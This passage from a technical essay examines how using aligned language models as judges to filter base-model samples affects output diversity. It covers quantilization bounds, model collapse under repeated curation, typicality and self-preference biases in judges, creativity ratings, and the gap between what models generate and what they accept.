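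The bound also limits only how much more likely a filter can make a bad answer, so a filter that accepts half of all samples can still remove an excellent answer completely. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds the same asymmetry in a more general setting, where an output's true value is its score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out. Quantilization has the best guarantee when the hidden part has a ceiling, so that the score can greatly overrate an output but underrate it only by a limited amount. When overrating is limited instead, the best guarantee comes from either sampling the base distribution unchanged or maximizing the score. A judge that marks down an unusual good answer is underrating it, so Taylor's guarantee does little to protect coverage.

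Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, training them to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. On all three tasks, they did better than agents trained to maximize the flawed score. Only one task showed a clear improvement over imitating all the demonstrations, and it was not the task the guarantee covered.

### Losing a rare good answer

Suppose a good answer makes up 2% of the base model's samples and passes the filter half the time. Each draw then has a 1% chance of producing a surviving copy. The chance of at least one copy in $n$ draws is $1 - 0.99^n$, which reaches 95% at

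$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 300.$$

Without a filter, an operator needs about 150 draws for a 95% chance of getting at least one copy of an answer that makes up 2% of the base model's samples. If the filter passes that answer only 5% of the time, the chance of keeping it on each draw falls to 0.1%, and the operator needs about 3,000 draws. As a rule of thumb, the number of draws needed is 3 divided by the product of the answer's share and its pass rate. Keeping at least one copy of every answer in a set of rare answers takes more draws than keeping one of them. For fifty answers, each with a 2% share and a 50% pass rate, a 95% chance of keeping them all takes about 690 draws.

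Whether the 3,000 draws reduce variety depends on how often the other answers pass the filter. If the filter passes 5% of every kind of answer, 3,000 draws leave 150 survivors, and the rare answer is still 2% of them. The operator has drawn more samples but lost no variety. If the other answers pass half the time, the same 3,000 draws leave nearly 1,500 survivors, and the rare answer is only 0.2% of them. A user would have to read about 500 survivors, on average, to find it once.

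### When the judge makes mistakes

Real judges accept some bad text and reject some good text. Let $g$ be the good share of the pool, $t$ the share of good samples that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of bad samples that it accepts. The precision of the filter, meaning the good share of what it keeps, is

$$\frac{g\,t}{g\,t + (1-g)\,f}.$$

In a pool where 10% of the samples are good, a lenient judge might accept 90% of the good samples and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 draws, it would keep 9 good samples and 9 bad ones, for a precision of 50%. A stricter judge might accept 50% of the good samples and 1% of the bad ones, keeping 5 good samples and about 0.9 bad ones out of 100 draws. Precision rises to about 85%, but the stricter judge rejects half the good samples, and each good sample kept takes 20 draws instead of about 11.

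A better prompt or a second judge can also raise precision, without a stricter bar. If a better prompt made half the pool good, the lenient judge would reach 90% precision and still keep 90% of the good samples. In the original pool, requiring two lenient judges to accept each sample would also give 90% precision, while keeping 81% of the good samples. This assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent. Two judges with the same typicality bias would tend to reject the same unusual answers, and the second would add less precision than calculated here.

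Precision and the share of good samples kept also don't show which good samples the judge rejects. Suppose the good tenth of the pool consists of four familiar answers, each making up 2% of all samples, and twenty unusual ones, each making up 0.1%. The lenient judge passes 95% of the familiar samples and 70% of the unusual ones, which averages to the 90% above. Two versions of the strict judge both average 50%. The even one passes 50% of both kinds, and the uneven one passes 60% of the familiar samples and 10% of the unusual ones.

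| Judge | Precision | Good samples kept | Unusual share of good survivors | Different good answers surviving from 1,000 draws (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100% | 20% | 16.6 |
| Lenient | 50% | 90% | 16% | 14.1 |
| Strict, even | 85% | 50% | 20% | 11.9 |
| Strict, uneven | 85% | 50% | 4% | 5.9 |

The two strict judges have the same precision and keep the same number of good samples, so an operator who checks only precision and the share kept could not tell them apart. However, the even judge keeps twice as many different answers.

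Drawing more samples would fix only part of the problem. With 10,000 draws, about 16.6 different answers pass the uneven judge, as many as appear in 1,000 unfiltered draws. But unusual answers are still only 4% of the good outputs that pass, so a user who sees ten good outputs has about a 33% chance of finding an unusual one, compared with 89% under the even judge.

### Selecting again after retraining

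Developers often train a new model on the samples a filter keeps, and may then sample from that model and filter again. If each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of the kept samples, keeping the top half and retraining ten times is equivalent to keeping about the top 0.1% once. A single pass that strict needs about 1,000 draws per kept sample, but each of the ten rounds needs only two. Retraining therefore lets an operator filter this strictly without the large number of draws that would normally discourage it.

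*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a gentler selection rule. In each round, a curator picks outputs of the current model by soft best-of-N with $\lambda = 1$, from $K$ candidates per pick, and the next model trains only on the picks. For large $K$, each round tilts the distribution once more with $\beta = 1$, so $t$ rounds are equivalent to a single tilt with $\beta = 1/t$. Selection that barely distorts the output when used once can therefore collapse it when repeated. With the indulgent judge's scores for A to E, A's share is 38% after one round and 90% after ten.

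For any pool size $K$ of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward available. As long as the rewards vary, their expected exponential rises. It cannot rise above $e^{r_*}$, so in the long run it reaches that maximum and the variance falls to zero. The proof assumes that the same reward applies in every round and that each new model reproduces the curated distribution exactly. The reward must also have an upper limit, and the initial model must give some probability to outputs arbitrarily close to it.

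The variance of the reward disappears, but the answers can still differ. If the initial model gives positive probability to the top-scoring answers, the process converges to the initial distribution restricted to those answers. With a strict ranking, only A remains. If the judge gives all five usable answers the same top score, all five remain, and A has the same 29% share that a single threshold filter would give it.

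The result is less favorable in practice because real models learn from finite samples. If an answer makes up 2% of the samples that pass the filter, there is a 13% chance that a training set of 100 such samples won't include it, and the next model may then never produce it.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrate the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 pictures, and the selection kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes, as expected. A second experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward was not designed to favor any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more uneven. A judge of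 text could cause the same drift just by being more confident in its verdicts on familiar answers.

#### More than one preference

Disagreement among curators does not necessarily prevent collapse. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) adds individual variation to the curators' shared reward and still finds the same kind of convergence. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) model a developer who selects the training data and a public that then selects from the new model's outputs. If the two share any favorite answers, only those survive in the long run. Otherwise, the public's preference determines which of the developer's favorites survive.

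The outcome is different when the curators take turns. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which each selection uses one of two rewards, chosen at random with fixed odds. An answer then needs the approval of only one curator, so both curators' favorites can survive. The proof requires that the two groups of favorites don't overlap, that each reward scores the other group clearly lower, and that the share of all other answers shrinks in every round. The more clearly the rewards separate the two groups, the closer each group's final share comes to how often its reward is used.

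On CIFAR-10, Falahati and colleagues measured the entropy of the class proportions, which is zero when every picture belongs to one class and 2.30 nats when all ten classes are equally common. It was 0.032 with one preference, 1.098 with two used equally often, and 1.687 with five. With two preferences split 30/70, it was only 0.036, almost as low as with one. They also retrained GPT-2, a small language model, with two rewards for different text lengths, and the lengths stayed more varied when the two targets were further apart. Length is a much simpler preference than quality, so this is weak evidence about judges of open-ended text. Answers that none of the chosen rewards favor also still disappear under this method.

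#### Mixing in uncurated data

Adding data from a fixed reference distribution in every round is a more general protection. The reference can be real data or samples from the initial model. If a fraction $s$ of the training data is curated, the next model gives every answer at least $1-s$ times its probability in the reference, whatever the curator prefers. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected exponential of the reward still rises above its starting level, and that the KL divergence from the reference stays bounded if $s$ is below $1/K$. With $K=4$ candidates per choice and $s=0.1$, the bound is 0.41 nats, and no answer becomes more than 1.5 times as common as in the reference. In their CIFAR-10 test, with a third of the data curated, the class proportions stayed roughly uniform while the reward rose and then leveled off.

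When the reference is a base model, this protection also covers its bad text. If 30% of the base model's output is unusable and 10% of the training data is curated, at least 27% of the retrained model's output will still be unusable, so the operator would still have to filter that model's output.

The share of uncurated data also has to stay constant. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, study a training set that starts with real data and adds a batch of selected samples in every round. The real data stays in the set, but if each batch is as large as the original data, it makes up only 1% of the total after 99 rounds. Earlier work had shown that accumulating data this way prevents collapse when there is no selection. Qiao and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, the variance still falls to zero if each round keeps only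 the samples closest to a fixed target. Their motivating case is a hospital that checks synthetic patient records against its own, which cover only some kinds of patient. The hospital may reject records that are realistic for kinds of patient it has never seen.

A stricter filter may not even raise reward when models train on each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyzes two models that also train on each other's outputs. With enough real data in both training sets, the two models settle at a stable point, but curating one model's data more heavily can lower either model's reward at that point. In the paper's simulation, more curation of the first model raised the second model's reward when the link between them was weak and lowered it when the link was strong.

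## What aligned judges prefer

Real judges, unlike the invented indulgent and fussy judges of answers A to E, get their standards from training data. Researchers have measured several of their preferences, usually to find out whether a model can replace a human rater. For selection from a base model, these measurements help show whether a judge gives higher scores to more common answers, and whether it ranks some answers above others that readers would call equally good.

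### Typicality bias in preference data

Reward models learn the preferences of whoever made the choices in their training data. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to trust text that is easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favor familiar text for these reasons, and that this typicality bias is a fundamental cause of mode collapse.

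Zhang and colleagues' main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. For each answer, they computed the average log-probability per token under a base model. They then fitted a logistic regression that uses the difference in log-probability to predict which answer was rated more helpful. The coefficient, α, would be zero if typicality made no difference. It was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

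When one answer was a standard deviation more typical than the other, raters found it more helpful about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The odds were 1.42 to 1 with the first base model and 1.47 to 1 with the second. The bias is modest in any one pair, but collecting more pairs doesn't remove it. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, even a reward model that estimated people's preferences perfectly would have the same bias.

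Another possible explanation for the regression is that familiar text is better. The answers in each pair matched on correctness, but one could still be clearer or more complete. Length may also contribute, because the later words of a long answer are often easier to predict and raters may like the extra detail.

*Verbalized Sampling* reports a broader test with the same weakness. It measured how often a base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability, using 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. Across five base models, agreement ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. The lowest figure is within sampling error of chance, but most of the others are not. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's preferences, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters. The test didn't match the answers for quality at all, so some agreement would appear simply because good writing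 is more probable than bad writing.

#### What the bias does to the distribution

Suppose that a reward consists of an answer's true quality $u(y)$ plus a bonus for typicality:

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \ln p(y).$$

As before, $p(y)$ is the base model's probability. Putting this reward into the tilted distribution gives

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{(u(y) + \alpha \ln p(y))/\beta} = p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

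The bonus raises each base probability to a power greater than 1. Answers with the same true quality therefore differ only in this raised probability. *Verbalized Sampling* derives this result for preference training with the base model as the reference. It also holds when an operator uses the reward to select from the base model's samples.

In the table below, A to E are equally good single-token answers, and the judge rejects all unusable text. When α equals β, the power is 2, so each answer's relative weight is the square of its base probability. A's share is then 0.04/0.105, or 38%, compared with 29% under an unbiased filter.

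| Selection | Power | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typicality bias | 1 | 29% | 21% | 21% | 14% | 14% |
| α = 0.57, β = 1 | 1.57 | 34% | 22% | 22% | 11% | 11% |
| α = β | 2 | 38% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| α = 0.57, β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 76% | 11% | 11% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A gentle tilt therefore keeps most of the variety even with a biased judge, but best-of-N can lose most of it. If the answers are otherwise exactly equal, any positive α, however small, ranks A first, and best-of-16 then returns A 97% of the time. With a threshold filter, the bonus changes nothing as long as every acceptable answer still passes.

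For longer answers, the power is a poor measure of the bias. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the power becomes $1 + \alpha/(\beta n)$, which is only 1.06 at β = 0.1 and 100 tokens. But long texts differ enormously in probability, so even a power close to 1 can matter. If two answers of equal length are one standard deviation apart in typicality, the bias multiplies the odds in favor of the more typical one by 1.42 at β = 1 and by $1.42^{10}$, or about 33, at β = 0.1.

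The effect of this bias on the variety of ideas is less clear. An average over a hundred tokens reflects wording more than content, so a common idea in odd phrasing can count as less typical than a rare idea in smooth prose. The HelpSteer regression doesn't separate wording from content. A judge with this bias might mainly make the selected samples more uniform in style.

#### Whose favorites return

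A judge with this kind of typicality bias rewards base-model probability, so it favors the base model's most common answers, which may differ from the aligned model's. When asked for a reputed job, Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually answered "data scientist", but such a judge would favor whichever job the base model names most often.

Suppose the aligned model gives D 90% of the time and each of the other four answers 2.5% of the time. With a judge that has typicality bias at power 2, the output is still A 38% of the time and D only 10%. If the judge's score is instead the aligned model's own log-probability, applied as a tilt with β = 1, each base probability is multiplied by the aligned model's probability, so the output is D 86% of the time and A 5%.

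A judge whose selections resemble the base model's most frequent acceptable answers reduces variety, and so does one whose selections resemble the aligned model's usual output. Only the second brings back the repetition that the operator wanted to escape. An operator can tell which kind of judge they have by comparing the samples it keeps with both models' typical answers.

### Familiar text and the judge's own text

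Studies of chatbots as judges give some evidence that they favor text with the aligned model's habits. These studies often use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so a text whose tokens each have a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Low perplexity means the text is close to what the model would write.

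In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers to the same request. Eight models, now old, judged the pairs in both orders. In pairs that included its own answer, GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the 1,960 cases where they preferred that answer, but in only 42.5% of the 278 cases where they preferred the other one. The difference between the two rates, 0.52, is the measure of self-preference. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also favored their own answers, while three weaker models slightly undervalued theirs.

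The figure for GPT-4 probably overstates its bias, because individual votes are noisy and GPT-4 was much stronger than most of its rivals. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and voters pick the better answer 90% of the time. People then prefer GPT-4's answer in 86% of pairs, close to the actual 88%. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it, since most votes against it would be mistakes. That judge would score 0.67 on the measure despite having no self-preference.

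The perplexity results are more relevant to selection. Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each one. This was possible for only six of the judges because the necessary probabilities aren't available for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Four of the six favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, which suggests that familiarity drives the preference more than authorship. In additional tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded more strongly to perplexity than people did.

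People also preferred low-perplexity answers, though less strongly than these judges did, so part of the judges' preference may be justified by quality. If fluent answers are usually better, a judge that is more consistent than an individual voter will choose them more often. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference between the judges and people is error.

#### Newer judges

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided noisy votes by comparing answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the twenty models then judged pairs that included its own answer and pairs that did not, seeing every pair in both orders. The bias is the rate at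 which a judge chose its own answer in both orders, minus the rate at which it chose an arbitrarily designated answer in both orders when neither was its own.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
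| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight of the twenty judges favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. More capable models were not reliably less biased. Asking judges to choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and taking the majority choice, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove the effects of order and of general preferences for a style, but it can't fully do so. Because the designated answer in a third-party pair is arbitrary, the baseline should reach about 50% at most, however strongly the judge prefers a style. A judge that prefers numbered lists and also writes them would still appear to prefer its own answers. This ambiguity hardly matters for selection from a base model. The judge has written none of the candidates, so only its preference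 for text like its own can influence the result.

Perplexity also explains less of a judge's choices than the older results might suggest. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave judges a correct and an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions, with one answer often in another language. Using M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge in several languages, they compared the judge's preference with the difference in perplexity between the answers. Higher perplexity went with less preference, but the correlations were only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squared, these correlations mean that perplexity accounted for about 9 to 16% of the variation in preference.

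Those numbers could understate the effect on open-ended text. Each of these questions had one correct answer, so the judge had something besides familiarity to go by. Zhou and colleagues also note that differences in phrasing add noise to their perplexity measurements, and noise weakens a correlation. Even so, the judge favored English answers more than perplexity predicted. Knowing an answer's language improved the prediction most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. A judge can therefore disfavor a whole category of answers for reasons that a check on perplexity would miss.

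### Answers of similar quality

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how well judges rank good answers against each other. They collected 31,250 human annotations of models' answers to 50 open-ended prompts. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. The other 12,500 annotations came from asking people to choose between two answers, with ten pairs per prompt and 25 people per pair.

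Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with three kinds of automatic score. Fifty-six language models scored each answer by its perplexity, six reward models gave their usual scores, and four language models graded the answers from written instructions. All three kinds of score matched human judgments less well when the comparison was limited to answers of similar human-rated quality, or to answers the annotators disagreed about. Both results held for ratings and for pairwise comparisons, and under several ways of choosing the subsets.

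A judge's scores can correlate less with human ratings among similar answers even if the judge is just as accurate there, because those answers differ less in quality. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 across all answers. If researchers keep only answers whose ratings have half the original spread, the correlation falls to about 0.28, even though the judge's errors are no larger.

The cause makes little difference for selection. Among answers of similar quality, the winner of best-of-N depends largely on something other than what people prefer on average. This reduces the variety of ideas only if selection favors the same kind of answer each time, and *Artificial Hivemind* doesn't identify which other preferences decide the winner.

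A filter based on average ratings can also reject disputed answers that many readers would consider excellent. Suppose half of the annotators rate a strange metaphor 5 and the other half rate it 1, while everybody rates a river metaphor 3. Both average 3, so a judge that predicted the average perfectly would score them the same, and a filter that required at least a 4 would reject both. Predicting average opinion more accurately would not help. The operator would have to lower the threshold or use several judges with different preferences.

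### Creative and unusual answers

If aligned judges simply preferred ordinary text, asking them to reward creativity might correct the problem. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) tested this with marketing ideas for 100 brands. In the study, 678 people who work in advertising and marketing made 11,012 pairwise comparisons of ideas from 16 models. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the same pairs under three sets of instructions, one of which explicitly told them to reward surprising ideas.

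The judges' rankings of the 16 models correlated with people's rankings at between 0.04 and 0.63, depending on the judge, the instructions and the kind of idea. Agreement was highest for Claude 4 Sonnet on deliberately wild ideas and lowest for Gemini 2.0 Flash on short insights about a brand. Telling the judges to reward surprise changed their rankings only slightly. For ordinary campaign ideas, it lowered Claude's correlation with people from 0.48 under a standard creative brief to 0.36. The judges often placed OpenAI's o3 near the top, while people placed it near the middle. Bhat and colleagues conclude that such a judge is at most a "coarse filter".

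The people's favorite model would beat their least favorite only about 61% of the time, which limits how well any judge could match their ranking. With 16 models, a correlation must be about 0.5 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and only 5 of the 27 correlations exceed that. All 27 are positive, however, so the judges probably share some taste with the professionals. The study compares rankings of models, and a judge could do better or worse at choosing between individual ideas.

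In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested individual ideas. They first asked six models to rate the importance of 26 standards that people use to judge creativity. On average, the models treated 17 of them as important. They rated novelty highest and gave little weight to brand, fashion and market size. Because the models were rating standards in the abstract, these results are compatible with a preference for typical answers. A model can rate novelty as most important and still score a familiar idea above a novel one when comparing them side by side.

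The next experiment used 1,103 ideas that 293 people had written for two workplace problems and a water-saving task. The six models' average scores correlated at 0.50 with the average scores of three trained human evaluators, and individual models' correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. The models that had endorsed more of the human standards agreed more closely with the evaluators, although six models are too few to establish a general rule.

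A correlation of 0.5 is useful for a lenient filter but weak for a strict one. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, discarding the half of the ideas with the lowest model scores keeps about 84% of the human evaluators' top tenth, while keeping only the models' top tenth keeps about a third of the evaluators' top tenth. The strict filter uses the same judge but relies on fine distinctions that the judge makes poorly.

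Lyu and colleagues also asked people and models to rate the creativity of 15 Kickstarter products, with or without information about their social, market and reputational context. The information changed the ratings of the 1,195 human participants but left the models' ratings largely unchanged. It may be reasonable for models to ignore a brand name when judging an idea. But the result means that models and people disagree partly about what counts as creative, and better detection of quality would not remove that part of the disagreement.

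#### When unusual text looks fake

*BARE* provides another test of how a judge treats unusual text. It describes a data-generation system in which an aligned model rewrites a base model's drafts. Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o three real entries from a dataset and one generated by a model, and asked it to pick out the generated one. They used the failure rate as a measure of quality, reasoning that good synthetic text should be hard to tell from real text. Random guessing would fail 75% of the time.

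| Type of text | Failures on base-model text | Failures on aligned-model text |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general questions) | 77% | 90% |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | 31% | 73% |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 44% | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench (predicting program output) | 57% | 49% |
| Enron (emails) | 74.5% | 85% |
| Newsgroups (forum messages) | 78% | 82% |

The base model was Llama-3.1-70B, and the aligned model was its instruction-tuned version. GPT-4o was worse at identifying the aligned model's text than the base model's in five of the six datasets. The exception was LiveCodeBench, where the base model had repeated phrases from the real examples in its prompt.

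On several tests, GPT-4o failed well over 75% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In the HotpotQA test, it identified the aligned model's entry in only 10% of cases and called a real entry synthetic in the other 90%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the aligned model reproduced the most common patterns in the data, while the real entries included less common ones, which GPT-4o mistook for synthetic text. If so, this is a direct example of a judge rejecting good text because it is unusual.

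They didn't test this explanation by checking which real entries GPT-4o chose. The aligned model's text might also have seemed more polished than the real entries. Much of the base model's lower score probably reflects genuine faults, since a judge should reject a mathematics problem with a wrong solution. An operator can still reduce the risk by asking the judge whether a candidate contains a specific error instead of whether the text looks natural, because a judge asked about naturalness may reject rare but good answers.

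### Many users with one judge

A judge's preferences have a larger effect when many people use the same judge. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people and AI creating together, notes that when many people use one model both to propose ideas and to rank them, their choices are correlated. Each user may be satisfied with the result and have no way of knowing that others received the same one.

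The review describes how this happens when people share a generator. In one study, people invented a toy from a brick and a fan. Ideas from people working without AI were all unique, but 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT overlapped with others, and nine participants independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Another analysis found that each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with other tools, so the narrowing appeared only when researchers compared different people's work. Generating ideas with a base model would make them more varied, but selecting among them with a shared judge could bring the overlap back.

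Suppose a thousand users each draw a separate pool of 16 candidates and keep the one their judge ranks highest. If they all use a judge that ranks A first, about 970 of them get A. If the users are split equally among five judges, each ranking a different one of the five answers first, each answer reaches about a fifth of the users. Each judge is equally narrow in both cases, but the second group as a whole keeps all five answers.

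A shared threshold filter does less damage because users can still receive different answers that pass, but any answer it wrongly rejects is lost to everyone. If ten judges each had an independent 50% chance of accepting an unusual answer, at least one would accept it 99.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a single judge. Using several models raises that chance only if their preferences differ. The creativity studies suggest that they do to some extent, because changing the judge changed which ideas or models scored well.

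Human judges would not necessarily favor novelty. Youngblood and colleagues describe an analysis of 130,882 chains of images on Artbreeder, a site where users build on each other's pictures. Users preferred to remix simpler and less novel images, and the chains drifted toward a few themes. In a study of collaborative coding, AI raters gave inflated scores and preferred their own outputs, but replacing a human selector with an AI did no harm as long as a person still wrote the instructions.

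Human selectors disagree with one another. The 25 annotators in *Artificial Hivemind* often split over which of two answers was better, so if each had chosen for themselves, both answers would have been chosen by some of them. A single judge with consistent verdicts gives them all the same answer.

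## Whether a model that samples narrowly also judges narrowly

An aligned model that answers "data scientist" seven times out of ten when asked for a job may still accept "dentist" when a base model proposes it. A model has to spread its probability over many texts to write varied answers, but it can judge an existing text without doing so. Repetitive output therefore doesn't prove that a model's judgments are narrow.

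### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a target distribution and asked for one draw per call. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, the model returned A in all 200 calls. When the target changed to 30% A and 70% B, the output switched to B, so the model was responding to the instruction. On four other uneven or two-peaked targets, one answer made up at least 98% of calls, and on a uniform choice among the numbers 1 to 5, one number made up 94.3%. On some targets, the first choice was over a million times as probable as the second, a gap too large for any permitted randomness setting to close.

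Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. On a second set of five targets, eight ways of asking for single draws gave average errors of 0.43 to 0.52. When they asked the model to describe the whole distribution in one call, the error was 0.03. The prompt stated the target, so the model only had to repeat it, which makes the comparison less impressive.

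A test on 100 questions from US opinion surveys is more informative, because the model had to estimate the distribution. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different personas, and the pooled answers had an average error of 0.46 against the real responses. Asking it for the distribution of responses in a single call gave an average error of 0.22. Even on the 25 questions that the model described worst, the error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas. The model therefore had information about less common opinions that its samples didn't reveal. But an error of 0.22 means that more than a fifth of the described probability was on the wrong answers.

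Instruction tuning made sampling worse in all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared.

| Model | Base: average sampling error | Instruction-tuned: average sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A model that always returned the most likely answer would have an error of 0.54 on these targets, so the tuned Qwen model had collapsed completely. In the OLMo-2 family, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44.

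Stated distributions can also be narrow or unreliable. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models to state how likely a traveler was to choose each of 300 US airports. Repeated calls to one model soon settled on the same top destinations, but different models disagreed. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes. Changing the traveler or the context in the prompt produced a divergence of only 0.13 to 0.33. Distributions as far apart as the Llama models' can't all be accurate, though these figures don't show which are wrong. For trips from Indianapolis, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave nonzero probability to only 19 airports in one call and 32 over twenty calls.

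None of these experiments tested models as graders. A model could correctly estimate that 5% of people hold an opinion and still give a low score to an essay defending it. But the results do show that a model can have information about an answer it never writes.

#### When a judge needs randomness

A threshold filter doesn't need a random judge, because the base model supplies the variety. If the judge accepts good answers, it is harmless for it to nearly always give the same verdict on a given answer, and even useful, because it makes the filter consistent.

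Narrow sampling becomes a problem when a selector has to accept some candidates only part of the time. *Flipping Against All Odds* uses a model as an accept-or-reject filter on coin flips from an outside source. If the flips are fair and the target is 75% heads, an exact filter accepts every head and a third of the tails. A model that accepts every head but always gives the same verdict on tails will produce 50% heads if it accepts all the tails, or 100% if it rejects them all. The same problem affects a tilted distribution if the judge itself makes the random decision to accept or reject. It is safer to have the judge state a score and let ordinary code make the random draw.

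### Agreement between generating and judging

The generator-validator gap is the mismatch between what a model writes and what it accepts. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts by defining a model as consistent if it writes an answer and then, when prompted, judges that answer correct. This definition covers only answers the model writes itself, while selecting base-model samples depends on how the aligned model judges answers it rarely writes.

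In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) used a wider set of candidates. They correlated the log-odds that the model would write each candidate with the log-odds that it would answer "yes" when asked whether the candidate was right. In one case, Gemma-2-2B's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but the model answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

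Their results include one model with and without instruction tuning, which gives a rare comparison before and after alignment.

| Candidates | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitutes, good and bad | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Word substitutes, good only | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Trivia answers, correct only | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Alignment made little difference on word substitutes and slightly raised the correlation on trivia. Correlations are higher in the first row than in the second partly because a model that is accurate at both sampling and judging will favor good candidates over bad ones in both. The rows limited to good candidates matter more for variety, and their correlations are low.

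This evidence is thin, however. It covers one small model, and the judging prompts for the version without instruction tuning included worked examples. The correlations also pool answers to different questions, whereas a selector chooses among answers to the same question.

In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed the correlation separately for each prompt. For instruction-tuned Gemma models, it averaged 0.16 on tasks with verifiable instructions, 0.34 on programming problems and 0.32 on naming members of a category. The candidate sets mixed correct and incorrect answers, and the paper doesn't report corresponding figures for base models.

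#### Why the two should differ

When a question has several right answers, a model's probability of writing an answer shouldn't perfectly match its confidence that the answer is correct. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of naming a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, so a good judge should accept both with near certainty, but nobody would expect a model to write them equally often.

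They make this precise with an idealized speaker who may be unsure which answers are correct. Asked for a correct answer, the speaker gives only answers it believes to be correct, and asked for a wrong one, only answers it believes to be wrong. Let $V(y)$ be the speaker's probability that $y$ is correct. Let $G(y)$ be the probability of giving $y$ when asked for a correct answer, and $W(y)$ the probability when asked for a wrong one. Then

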